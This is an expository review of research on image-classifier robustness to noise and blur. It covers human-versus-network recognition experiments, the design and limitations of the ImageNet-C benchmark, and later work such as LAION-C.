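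The test also favored deblurring because the images had no added noise. Deblurring strengthens the frequencies that the blur weakened. For a Gaussian blur with σ = 2, a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels must be strengthened about 140 times, and simple deblurring strengthens any noise at that frequency just as much. However, the original VGG-16 had never trained on deblurred images, which may contain artifacts. Fine-tuning it on them might have raised the 87.00%, but Vasiljevic and colleagues did not try this.

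Denoising has given more modest results. In *Enhancing the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks on Quality Degraded Datasets*, Yim and Sohn put three standard denoising filters in front of an Inception v3 network and fine-tuned it on filtered clean photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. This helped in some cases but lowered accuracy on the original images.

Yim and Sohn then combined two networks, one for the original image and one for the filtered version, with a shared final layer. With the best filter, accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose by 3 to 5 points, for example from 48.15% to 53.57% at the second of four severities. They compared this pair only with a single network, so some of the gain may come from having two networks rather than from the denoising.

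*Dirty Pixels* (2017) goes further by putting layers that repair the image in front of the classifier and adapting the classifier to their output. In the end-to-end form of this idea, training looks for the weights φ of the repair layers D and the weights θ of the classifier f that together minimise the classification loss:

min over φ, θ of L(f_θ(D_φ(y)), correct label)

The repaired picture doesn't have to look good. Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2021) explain in the journal version that an ordinary camera processes raw sensor data in separate steps, such as denoising, deblurring and compression, to produce a picture people find pleasing. Those steps may discard detail that a classifier could use.

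Dodge and Karam objected that the method requires the camera's noise and blur parameters, which are often unavailable for pictures from the internet. This objection is strong for a cloud service but much weaker for a camera manufacturer, who can measure the sensor's noise. Motion blur remains a problem even for the manufacturer, because it differs from shot to shot.

### What survives in 2025 and 2026

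Interest in raw sensor data has continued. *RAW-Adapter* (2025), which adapts pretrained vision models to raw camera images, and *RAWDet-7* (2026), a benchmark for object detection on such images, both cite *Dirty Pixels*.

Mixtures of whole networks are also still in use. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) uses a learned gate to combine complete object detectors. Other work puts the experts inside one network, which avoids storing a full network for each one. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025), which includes tests on ImageNet-C, uses 16 experts in each expert layer and sends each input to two of them. Training determines what each expert does, so none is assigned to blur or noise in advance. The router in DARA, the 2026 system for recognising individual animals, works more like Dodge and Karam's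 gate.

AR2, a 2025 repair method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same principle as stability training but matches the regions a network attends to instead of its output probabilities.

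## Comparison with human observers

Testing people on the same degraded images can help show why a network still makes mistakes after training on that degradation. If people can name the object, the image still contains enough information to identify it, and the mistakes come from the network or its training.

If people can recognize the object in a degraded image, the image still contains enough information to identify it, but it may also contain enough when they can't. In the 2017 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people did no better than guessing on photographs reduced to 1% of their original contrast, but VGG-16 classified 17.5% of them correctly, almost three times the rate expected from guessing.

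### Ten dog breeds and unlimited time

In 2017, Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose ten dog breeds, including the border collie, the basenji and the dalmatian, because related categories are hard to tell apart. Each person first looked through 25 clean photographs of each breed, which took a median of about 11 minutes.

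The participants then classified 50 other clean photographs, with an average accuracy of 92.9%. Dodge and Karam discarded the answers of one person who scored 8%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants had no time limit and took a median of six seconds per clean photograph. While choosing, they could look at the example photographs of any breed instead of relying on memory. They had no "don't know" option, because a network always gives an answer.

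In the main test, each photograph first appeared at the highest severity of noise or blur. If the person named the right breed, Dodge and Karam counted the photograph as correct at every lower severity. If not, they showed the photograph again later with less degradation. This order kept people from recognising a degraded photograph because they had already seen a clearer version. It also shortened the test, which would otherwise have required each person to view 1,200 images.

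Dodge and Karam gave the same test to VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. They started with networks already trained on ImageNet and gave each a new last layer for the ten breeds. They then fine-tuned one copy of each network on noisy versions of the 250 photographs that people had studied, and another copy on blurred versions.

People and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs, but people were far more accurate on degraded ones. Fine-tuning the networks narrowed this gap but did not close it. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. Both groups classified the same images, so the chosen levels of blur and noise can't explain this difference.

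However, the descending order inflates some of the scores. One lucky guess counts for all lower severities, so the accuracy of someone guessing at random would rise from 10% at the highest of the five severities to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% at the lowest. People could also work out that a returning photograph meant they had answered wrong the first time. A network that always gives the same answer gains nothing from extra attempts. The comparison is therefore fairest at the highest severity, where everyone has had only one attempt.

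Dodge and Karam also compared the mistakes that people and networks made. For each severity, they counted how often people and networks mistook each breed for each other breed, then calculated the correlation between the human and network counts. They generally found no significant correlation, and suggested that networks and people may represent images quite differently.

Dodge and Karam had too little data to support that conclusion. Each network classified only 100 photographs at each severity of noise or blur. A network that got half of them wrong would have made 50 errors across 90 possible confusions, an average of less than one each. With so few errors, the correlation could be weak even if the network tended to make the same mistakes as people. They acknowledge that a larger experiment would give more reliable correlations.

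### Sixteen categories at a glance

The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues was much larger, with 82,880 trials in a darkened laboratory. It tested only three to six people on each of its twelve manipulations, but each person completed more than a thousand trials. A trial had four steps:

1. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze.
2. The photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds.
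3. A noise pattern, called a mask, replaced it for another 200 milliseconds.
4. The person had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories.

The short display and the mask were meant to make the comparison fairer. Signals in these networks pass once from the first layer to the last, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later areas to earlier ones. The mask limits the effect of this feedback by interrupting processing that would otherwise continue after the photograph disappears.

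The table summarises how people compared with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, none of which had trained on the degradations.

| Result | Manipulations |
|---|---|
| About level | Greyscale, inverted colours |
| People ahead by a small margin | Low contrast, power equalisation, phase noise |
| People ahead by a larger margin | Uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation, eidolon scrambling |

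The smaller 2017 study gives exact figures for uniform noise. The last column shows how wide the noise could be before accuracy fell to roughly 46%.

| | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Width at about 46% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | 0.06 |

At a noise width of 0.1, people lost about five points of accuracy, while each network lost more than 45. People matched VGG-16's accuracy with noise 3.5 times as wide, and AlexNet's with noise almost six times as wide.

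The test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the pretrained networks had already trained on clean versions of them. This advantage makes VGG-16's lead on images without noise less impressive and the human lead on noisy images more convincing.

People had a smaller advantage over networks at low contrast. In the 2017 study, they did better than AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues point out that human vision adjusts to the average contrast in each part of a scene (contrast gain control). They suggest building a similar step into networks or training them on images with varied contrast.

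They also compared errors at equal accuracy, giving people stronger noise than the networks, because the networks make many more errors at equal severity. When accuracy was high, people and networks confused similar categories. As accuracy fell, their errors diverged, partly because the networks increasingly gave the same few answers, such as "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues offer a possible reason. People seem to perceive noise as a layer in front of the object, while a network may treat it as part of the object's texture. They didn't test this idea, but it fits later evidence that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture.

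### Do trained networks reach human accuracy?

Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks remained much less accurate than people. But in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of degraded image, and each network consistently beat people by a large margin on the kind it had trained on. They noted the difference from Dodge and Karam's result and concluded that an ordinary architecture and ordinary training are enough to outperform people, as long as the training and test degradations match.

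A third study helps to explain the disagreement. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested eight people in a laboratory on photographs of eight easily distinguished animals, including elephants, flamingos and crocodiles. Each photograph appeared for 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement. People scored 99.3% on clean images, so the short display alone did not hinder them. Networks not trained on degraded images were again much less accurate than people, but networks fine-tuned on such images came close to human accuracy at most severities, and people remained more accurate only at the highest.

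| | Dog breeds | Eight animals | Sixteen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 online, after one exclusion | 8 in a laboratory | 3 to 6 per manipulation, in a laboratory |
| Viewing time | Unlimited | 100 ms | 200 ms, then a mask |
| Photographs for training on degradation | 250 | 200 | About 240,000 |
| Training method | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | From scratch |
| Trained networks compared with people | Well below | Close, except at the highest severities | Well above |

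The two studies differ most in the amount of training data. The networks in the 2018 study trained on roughly a fifth of ImageNet, nearly a thousand times as many photographs as Dodge and Karam used. With 25 photographs of each breed, it is hard to learn to tell a basenji from a Staffordshire bull terrier in heavy noise, even if the program adds new noise every time.

But data can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in the eight-animal study had even fewer photographs and still came close to human accuracy. That study had an easier task and a much shorter viewing time. The easier task may have helped the networks more than the people. Dodge and Karam suggest that simple colour information might be enough to recognise some of these animals, and a flamingo still looks pink in a blurred photograph. The short display may also have lowered human accuracy on degraded images, because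 people couldn't look around for useful details. Both changed at once, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

Dodge and Karam argue that their 100-millisecond display tests an earlier stage of vision than the 200-millisecond display used by Geirhos and colleagues. This is doubtful, because Dodge and Karam showed a plain fixation cross after the photograph instead of a mask, so people could probably continue processing the image after it had gone.

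Fine-tuning itself is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Vasiljevic and colleagues recovered 87% of the accuracy lost to strong blur by fine-tuning VGG-16 on ImageNet's full training set.

The results are therefore compatible, since a network with many thousands of matching examples can outperform people who get only a glance, while one with 25 examples per category doesn't match people who can look for as long as they like. Repeating the dog experiment with ImageNet's full training set, which has about 1,200 photographs per category, would be a good test of this explanation. If the fine-tuned networks still fell short, viewing time or task difficulty would matter more than the amount of data.

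The dog experiment is more useful for judging whether degradation destroyed the information in an image. People recognised many images that fine-tuned networks got wrong, so at those severities the images still contained enough information to identify the breed. Similarly, when the large trained networks of 2018 beat people on noisy images, some of the human errors must come from the brief viewing time or the limits of human vision rather than from a loss of information in the image.

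### Had people already learned to cope with degradation?

People see through fog, rain and dirty windows all their lives, whereas a network trained only on clean photographs has little such experience. Some of the human advantage could therefore come from experience rather than a better visual system. Dodge and Karam raised this problem in their dog study. In the eight-animal study, they also criticised the 2017 work of Geirhos and colleagues as unfair to the networks because it compared people with networks that had no training on degraded images.

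Geirhos and colleagues replied that nobody could have had much experience with eidolon scrambling. At a medium strength (a reach of 8), people recognised 75.3% of the scrambled objects, compared with an average of 38.3% for the three networks. In 2018 they added that many of their other manipulations were also new to people. They gave the everyday example of someone who has never been in a shower of confetti but can still recognise objects at a carnival parade.

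The reply shows that people don't need practice with the exact manipulation, but it is less convincing about similar experiences. The researchers say eidolons are meant to resemble how objects look at the edge of the visual field, which people experience all the time. High-pass filtering leaves mostly outlines, much as a line drawing does. Phase noise and power equalisation have hardly any everyday counterpart, and the human lead was small on both. Uniform noise doesn't fit this pattern as well, because the human lead was large even though few people see such noise except on a badly tuned television.

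Mintun and colleagues found that a network performs better on a degradation if its training included a similar one. The same may be true of people, who have decades of varied visual experience and so probably encounter few new manipulations that are far from everything they have seen.

People probably learned little during the experiments themselves. In 2018 they practised for about ten minutes before each experiment, and no one saw the same photograph twice within an experiment. But the trained networks went through a large set of labelled, degraded photographs at least 100 times.

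The objection therefore affects the interpretation of the human lead more than its size. Some of the lead probably comes from experience, but people's experience carries over to new manipulations far better than the 2018 networks' training on degraded images did.

### Larger training sets, from 2021

Three years later, models had closed most of the gap with human observers. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people in 85,120 trials, nearly a fifth of which came from earlier experiments. Twelve of the 17 image sets used the 2018 manipulations. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures repainted in artistic styles, and pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask.

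This time several people classified exactly the same images, so the researchers could compare errors image by image. Their main measure, error consistency, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the images by chance. If they agree on 77%, κ is 0.28. A κ of 1 means they fail on the same images.

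The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the image sets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (a large convolutional network) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L (a vision transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with their captions) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50, large training set | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
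| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.2 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student and this version of ViT-L were more accurate than people on average. More training data made the largest difference. Of the two ResNet-50 networks, which share the same architecture, the one with the large training set scored almost 12 points higher. Adversarial training didn't help with ordinary degradation, and stronger adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to random damage.

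The best models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise and low contrast. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and blur, which was the only common camera fault among these five.

More accurate models made more human-like errors on blur and the other four datasets where people outperformed the models, but not on the remaining 12. Noisy Student was the most accurate model by far, but its errors matched people's about as poorly as AlexNet's did. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people of all the models, at 0.281, which was still well below the agreement between two people.

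Three features of the test favour the models or limit the result. Most of the models had trained on ImageNet, and the 12 older image sets reuse photographs from its training set, so these models had trained on clean versions of the test images. Geirhos and colleagues say that people, who saw each image only briefly, might do better with more time. The averages also leave out severities at which people scored below 20%, including the two widest levels of noise and the two strongest levels of blur, so the result covers images that people can still partly recognise.

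### Does the human lead persist in 2026?

For strong blur, it appears to persist. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 human answers and compared them with those of convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models. Instead of grouping images by a setting such as blur radius, they measured how hard each condition was for people:

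Δ = (mean score on degraded images − mean score on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

The score is the logit of each person's accuracy p, or log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. A more negative Δ means a harder condition. Δ puts blur and noise levels on the same scale of difficulty for people, which the severity settings can't do. The 65 degraded conditions ranged from ones barely harder than clean images to 11 in which people did no better than chance. Comparing models with people in those 11 conditions provides little information about human vision.

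The models were usually more accurate than people on clean or nearly clean images and often less accurate under blur that people found difficult but not impossible. At moderate difficulty, two people agreed more about which images were hard than a person and a model did. Some models came close to people on a narrower measure of whether two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category.

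The vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors. According to the paper's abstract, convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, but its introduction contradicts this and gives the reverse order. The paper uses the same human data as in 2021, so it can confirm the earlier lead on blur only with newer analysis, not with new participants.

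*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a network trained to imitate the development of human vision came closer to people on blurred images, without needing a huge set of photographs from the web. As Gaussian blur increased, its accuracy on objects and faces roughly followed human results from an earlier study, while the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 dropped sharply. Young infants see poorly, so the training probably included blurred images. If it did, part of the gain comes from training on the same kind of degradation used in the test, but the result also supports the idea that people owe some of their robustness to early experience with blur.

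Newer models that answer questions about pictures are harder to compare with people. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three fairly small models on 12 question sets while increasing Gaussian blur in seven steps. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points for Qwen-3B, 28.4 for Qwen-7B and 12.4 for LLaVA-7B between clean images and the strongest blur.

LLaVA-7B's smaller drop in accuracy doesn't mean it is more robust. Many of the models' answers stayed the same at every level of blur, even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. A model that can answer from the wording of the question loses no accuracy when the picture becomes unreadable. To judge whether such models handle blur as well as people do, these tests need human participants and a version without the picture.

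Recognising an object in a degraded image is also different from recognising the degradation. *DistortBench* (2026) asks people and vision-language models to name the type of damage in an image. The majority answer of three people was right for all 7 images with Gaussian blur but for only 6 of 16 with white noise. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people don't need to identify noise correctly to recognise objects despite it. By contrast, Dodge and Karam's mixture of experts depended on a gate that had learned to tell noise from blur.

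The lead that humans held over networks in 2017 and 2018 has thus disappeared for noise and low contrast when people see an image only briefly, but it remains for strong blur in the 2021 data. These later studies don't show how people and networks would compare with unlimited viewing time, the condition under which Dodge and Karam's participants did so well. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of new degradations for models trained on web-scale data, added more human tests from the same laboratory.

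## How the findings entered the design of ImageNet-C

By early 2018 studies had shown that degradation makes networks less accurate, but few of their results were comparable. Each group used different photographs, types of degradation and training methods. Each also set its own severity levels, so one group's strongest noise could be weaker than another's weakest. Researchers who claimed to have a more robust network could choose the blur radius that made it look best.

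Geirhos and colleagues offered their 2017 images and human answers as a possible benchmark, but these covered only four kinds of degradation and 16 categories. In July 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which was much larger. They hoped that one general dataset would stop researchers from changing the standard of success and cherry-picking results.

### One test for every network

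ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. That makes 75 degraded copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images, which anyone can download or generate again. Each of the four groups of corruptions also has an extra one for researchers to use while developing a method, so that they don't tune it on the test.

| Group | Types in the test | Extra type for development | Already in the main studies of 2016 and 2017 |
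|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle | Gaussian; salt-and-pepper in preliminary tests |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian | Defocus, motion, Gaussian |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) | None |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation | Contrast, JPEG |

Where possible, the program varies the corruption even at a fixed severity, so each picture gets its own fog cloud.

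For each corruption type, a network's corruption error is the sum of its top-1 error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE = Σ_s E_s(network) / Σ_s E_s(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types, so AlexNet scores 100% and a lower score is better.

Multiplying a network's corruption error by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption gives the network's ordinary error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's average error as 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness changes. ResNet-50's corruption errors of 80% and 57% on these corruptions therefore correspond to error rates of about 71% and 32%.

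The earlier studies had disagreed on whether ResNet or VGG is more robust to blur. ImageNet-C provided a shared test on which architectures could be compared properly. ResNet-50 did better than VGG-19 on all 15 of its corruptions, with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% against 88.9%.

Whether ResNet-50 was more robust than AlexNet still depended on the measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which uses how much corruption raises each network's error above its clean error, rather than the total error. ResNet-50 scored 105.0% and VGG-19 122.9% on this measure, both worse than AlexNet's 100%. They concluded that better architectures had become more accurate in general but hardly more robust.

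That conclusion is a little harsh, because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by 17 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%, and ResNet-50's by about 23, from 23.9% to 47%. ResNet-50 still made fewer errors on the compressed images, so someone working with such images would still choose it.

### What the papers document

The influence of the earlier studies is clearest in the rule about training. In July 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich banned training on any of the 75 corruptions. They are less consistent in the 2019 paper. They again write that networks should not be trained on the corruptions when they describe the data, but in the test procedure they ask researchers to state whether they trained on them, and call the practice "discouraged (see Section 2)".

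Section 2 reviews earlier work, including the studies by Vasiljevic, Zheng, Dodge and Karam, and Geirhos. The reference to this section documents the influence of earlier work but doesn't specify a particular finding. Two findings in the review could justify the rule. Gains on one corruption often fail to carry over to others, and training on noisy images can cause underfitting, meaning the network fits even its training data poorly.

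The more important reason is probably that training on one corruption doesn't carry over to others. If a network trains on the 15 test corruptions, we can no longer use its score to judge how it would do on a sixteenth. In an appendix to both versions of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that training directly on the test corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate a network's robustness.

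Hendrycks and Dietterich also justified their ban on training with ImageNet-C's corruptions without relying on the earlier experiments with networks. They argued that people cope easily with a new Instagram filter, so a test of networks should use corruptions the networks have not seen. In their 2018 paper, this was the only argument given alongside the ban. They reviewed mostly the same studies there but did not connect them to the ban.

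A second trace is easy to miss because of a numbering error. In the introduction to their 2018 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich attach a citation to the term "corruption robustness", but its number belongs to a paper on speech recognition. Most citation numbers in the first half of the paper are one too low. The number for ImageNet, for instance, belongs to the entry just before ImageNet's. Adding one to the number for "corruption robustness" leads to the 2016 blur study by Vasiljevic and colleagues.

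So Hendrycks and Dietterich regarded the blur study as an example of their topic, but they didn't necessarily take any part of ImageNet-C's design from it. In 2019 they used the term without a citation.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also borrowed openly from speech research. They describe existing collections of noisy test audio and adapted a remedy from that field, histogram equalisation, which standardises how the values in a signal are distributed. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 for five epochs on images processed with a local version of this method lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 74.5%.

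### What one can only infer

The earlier results may also explain the choice of corruptions. Vasiljevic and colleagues had found that training on defocus blur slightly lowered accuracy on straight-line motion blur, so a benchmark with only one type of blur would have missed such differences. ImageNet-C has four types of blur and three of noise, which together make up almost half of the corruptions averaged in the mCE.

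Hendrycks and Dietterich justify ImageNet-C's corruption types by where they occur rather than by earlier measurements. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors can cause impulse noise, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The link between the earlier blur results and the benchmark's four blur types is therefore a guess.

ImageNet-C also includes an elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the eidolon images of Geirhos and colleagues as "elastically deformed". They don't mention a connection, but those images may have suggested the distortion.

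The 2019 rule has an odd exception that might also go back to the earlier work. Researchers may train on other distortions, and the example given is uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on uniform noise didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise, or vice versa. If the same were true of all types of noise, the exception would be harmless. But Rusak and colleagues later found substantial transfer from speckle to Gaussian noise, so a network trained on uniform noise could do much better on ImageNet-C's noise corruptions without breaking the rule.

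Both versions of the ImageNet-C paper cite Dodge and Karam's two papers from 2017 but not their 2016 study. The 2016 study looks like the obvious predecessor of ImageNet-C, since both test pretrained networks on validation images degraded at several levels of severity. It may have influenced ImageNet-C indirectly.

### How accurate the summaries are

Many readers know the early studies only through the few sentences about them in the ImageNet-C paper, so it matters whether those sentences are right.

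Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Vasiljevic and colleagues as finding that fine-tuning on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others. They leave out that Vasiljevic and colleagues also stress, in their abstract, "a fair amount of generalization" between degrees and types of blur, and conclude that a single network can handle blur of unknown type. On strong defocus, training on camera shake gave about four-fifths of the gain from training on the matching blur.

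However, the original paper gives the pessimistic reading some support. In the caption to their main results table, Vasiljevic and colleagues take the small loss on line blur as a sign that there is no generalisation across blur types. The abstract and caption don't quite agree, and Hendrycks and Dietterich followed the caption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich add that fine-tuning on several blurs can marginally decrease performance. This is true but misleading, because the losses were small compared with the gain on strong defocus, and someone who read only the benchmark paper might think the 2016 remedy had failed. Vasiljevic and colleagues advised training on a diverse set of blurs unless one knows exactly which blur to expect. Their advice doesn't conflict with ImageNet-C's rule, which concerns the fairness of the test rather than how to build a camera system.

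The benchmark paper also credits the 2017 study by Geirhos and colleagues with the finding that fine-tuning on specific corruptions doesn't generalise. That study is mainly about people and ready-made networks, but a short appendix describes "preliminary experiments" with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned networks did much better on the degradation used in training, and even beat people on noisy low-contrast images. The improvement didn't seem to generalise well. For example, training on uniform noise gave no benefit on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues give no figures for these experiments and promise a full publication. The large training experiments came only in August 2018.

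The finding was almost certainly in the original text of the 2017 paper. The group must have revised the paper after June 2017, because the current text cites their 2018 conference paper. But the appendix still calls the full publication "in preparation", and Hendrycks and Dietterich already reported the finding in July 2018.

The credit is therefore correct, but it rests on one paragraph without data. The group's August 2018 paper has the strongest evidence from that period for Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule, but they don't cite it.

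Hendrycks and Dietterich simplify two other results. They write that people and networks make dissimilar errors, but Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors were similar on clean and lightly degraded images and diverged as the images got worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich also present Dodge and Karam's mixture of experts as a remedy for underfitting, but there was little underfitting, since a single network trained on both blur and noise did almost as well as the mixture.

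### Two earlier remedies on the new test

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the benchmark to check remedies that had looked good on narrower tests. One was stability training, which trains a network to match its outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image. Zheng and colleagues had found that it helped with JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with a stability term for five epochs. They tried three weights for the term and uniform noise with a maximum of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Every combination gave a higher mCE than the ordinary network's 76.7%, and none improved results even on the noise corruptions. They concluded that a method must be evaluated on a diverse test set before anyone can call it robust.

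The network in this experiment trained only on noise weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise with a maximum of 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.06, while the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08. Laermann and colleagues got much better results from stability training with Gaussian noise in 2019, so the settings may have been at fault rather than the method.

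Stability training did slightly better on ImageNet-P, a companion test that Hendrycks and Dietterich added in 2019. The test consists of short sequences in which a picture changes a little from frame to frame, and its score measures how often a network changes its answer, relative to AlexNet. The best stability-trained network scored 57%, against 58% for the ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues had designed the method for small differences between images, so a gain here is plausible, though one point is a small difference.

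The other remedy was to clean the image before classifying it. Hendrycks and Dietterich used non-local means, an established denoising method that averages similar patches of the image. A separate program estimated the noise in each image and set the strength of the denoising, so that clean images would stay almost unchanged. The mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%.

They attribute this to the filter removing fine detail even from images without noise. The network's losses on the other 12 corruptions cancelled its gains on the three noise corruptions. The explanation is plausible because a filter can remove the texture of fur or grass as if it were noise. Most tests before 2018 used only noisy images, so they could not have revealed the problem.

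The comparison is still a little unfair to denoising. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned the network on the histogram-equalised images, but they don't describe doing the same with the denoised ones. A network trained on denoised images might have lost less accuracy.

Neither remedy lowered the mCE nearly as much as using a better network without any repair. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, a later relative, cut the mCE to 68.2%, although clean error fell by only one point. In their texture experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and repainted images, which lowered the mCE to 69.3%.

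Hendrycks and Dietterich do not report testing the mixture of experts. They note that it assumes the corruptions are known beforehand, and their rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions meant that no network could have experts for them.

### What the benchmark left out

A single number for 15 corruptions is convenient, but it hides detail that the earlier studies had shown. Dodge and Karam's 2016 curves had nine to eleven severities for each degradation. ImageNet-C has five, and the corruption error adds them up. Take two invented networks with these error rates on Gaussian noise:

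| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 275% |
| Network B | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 275% |

AlexNet's error rates sum to 443%, so A and B both have a corruption error of 62%. But A is clearly better for a camera with slight noise, and B for one with heavy noise. An operator can't choose between them from the mCE alone, though a researcher can still publish all five error rates.

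ImageNet-C also lacks JPEG2000, which Dodge and Karam had tested in 2016. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't cite that study, so there is no sign that they considered JPEG2000 and decided against it.

ImageNet-C also applies its corruptions one at a time, except that its creators saved every image with light JPEG compression. Its scores therefore don't measure the extra harm that Rodner and colleagues had found from combined noise. In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich criticised Dodge and Karam for not testing combinations of known corruptions, though the same criticism applies to ImageNet-C. They removed the criticism in 2019.

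The light compression may lower accuracy somewhat on low-contrast images. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2017 that saving low-contrast pictures as JPEG instead of PNG lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 8.8 points on average, GoogLeNet's by 3.3 and AlexNet's by 1.6. The two groups may have used different compression settings and contrast levels, so these figures don't apply directly to ImageNet-C. But part of a network's error on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption could come from the file format.

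Hendrycks and Dietterich also left out human testing, which is understandable with a thousand categories. Yet they call the best classifiers "decidedly subhuman". They had to rely on the earlier human studies for that claim, and those studies used fewer categories and different severities. The claim was probably right in 2018, but ImageNet-C itself contains no evidence for it.

In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on corrupted images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 description of the dataset also omits this warning, and it introduces CIFAR-10-C, which consists of images of that size. Researchers still use CIFAR-10-C, so the warning still matters when a method scores well there and nowhere else.

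### The CURE datasets

Like ImageNet-C, the CURE ("challenging unreal and real environments") datasets were attempts at a shared test. Temel and colleagues introduced CURE-TSR, a set of degraded images of traffic signs, at a workshop in 2017 and followed it with CURE-OR, for everyday objects, in 2018.

There is no evidence that these datasets shaped ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich's July 2018 paper already included the 15 corruptions and didn't mention the datasets. They wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first benchmark for corruption robustness. In their 2019 paper, they mentioned the CURE datasets in one sentence and claimed only the first comprehensive benchmarks. They may have narrowed the claim in response to CURE, but they didn't explain the change.

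### Are the corruptions still unseen?

ImageNet-C's rule works only if researchers know which images their networks were trained on. In 2018 these were usually ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Even then, not every corruption was new to the networks, because ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files and JPEG compression is one of the test's corruptions. Most of those photographs are far less compressed than the most heavily compressed test images, though.

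Since then, many of the best vision models have trained on hundreds of millions of web images whose defects nobody has catalogued. Fanfei Li, Robert Geirhos and three colleagues argue in *LAION-C* that this training has already exposed such models to most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. A high score might therefore reflect familiarity with corruptions such as blur rather than an ability to handle new ones.

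They offer three pieces of evidence, all about LAION, a large public collection of web images with captions. They searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not how common they are. But rare examples may be enough, as Mintun and colleagues found for impulse noise.

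They also measured how far each benchmark is from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network converts every image into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features in two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Two collections with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new benchmark, so the new images are less like LAION's. But the distance includes all differences between two collections, including what the photographs show. One would have to subtract the distance for clean ImageNet photographs to know how much of the 40 comes from corruption.

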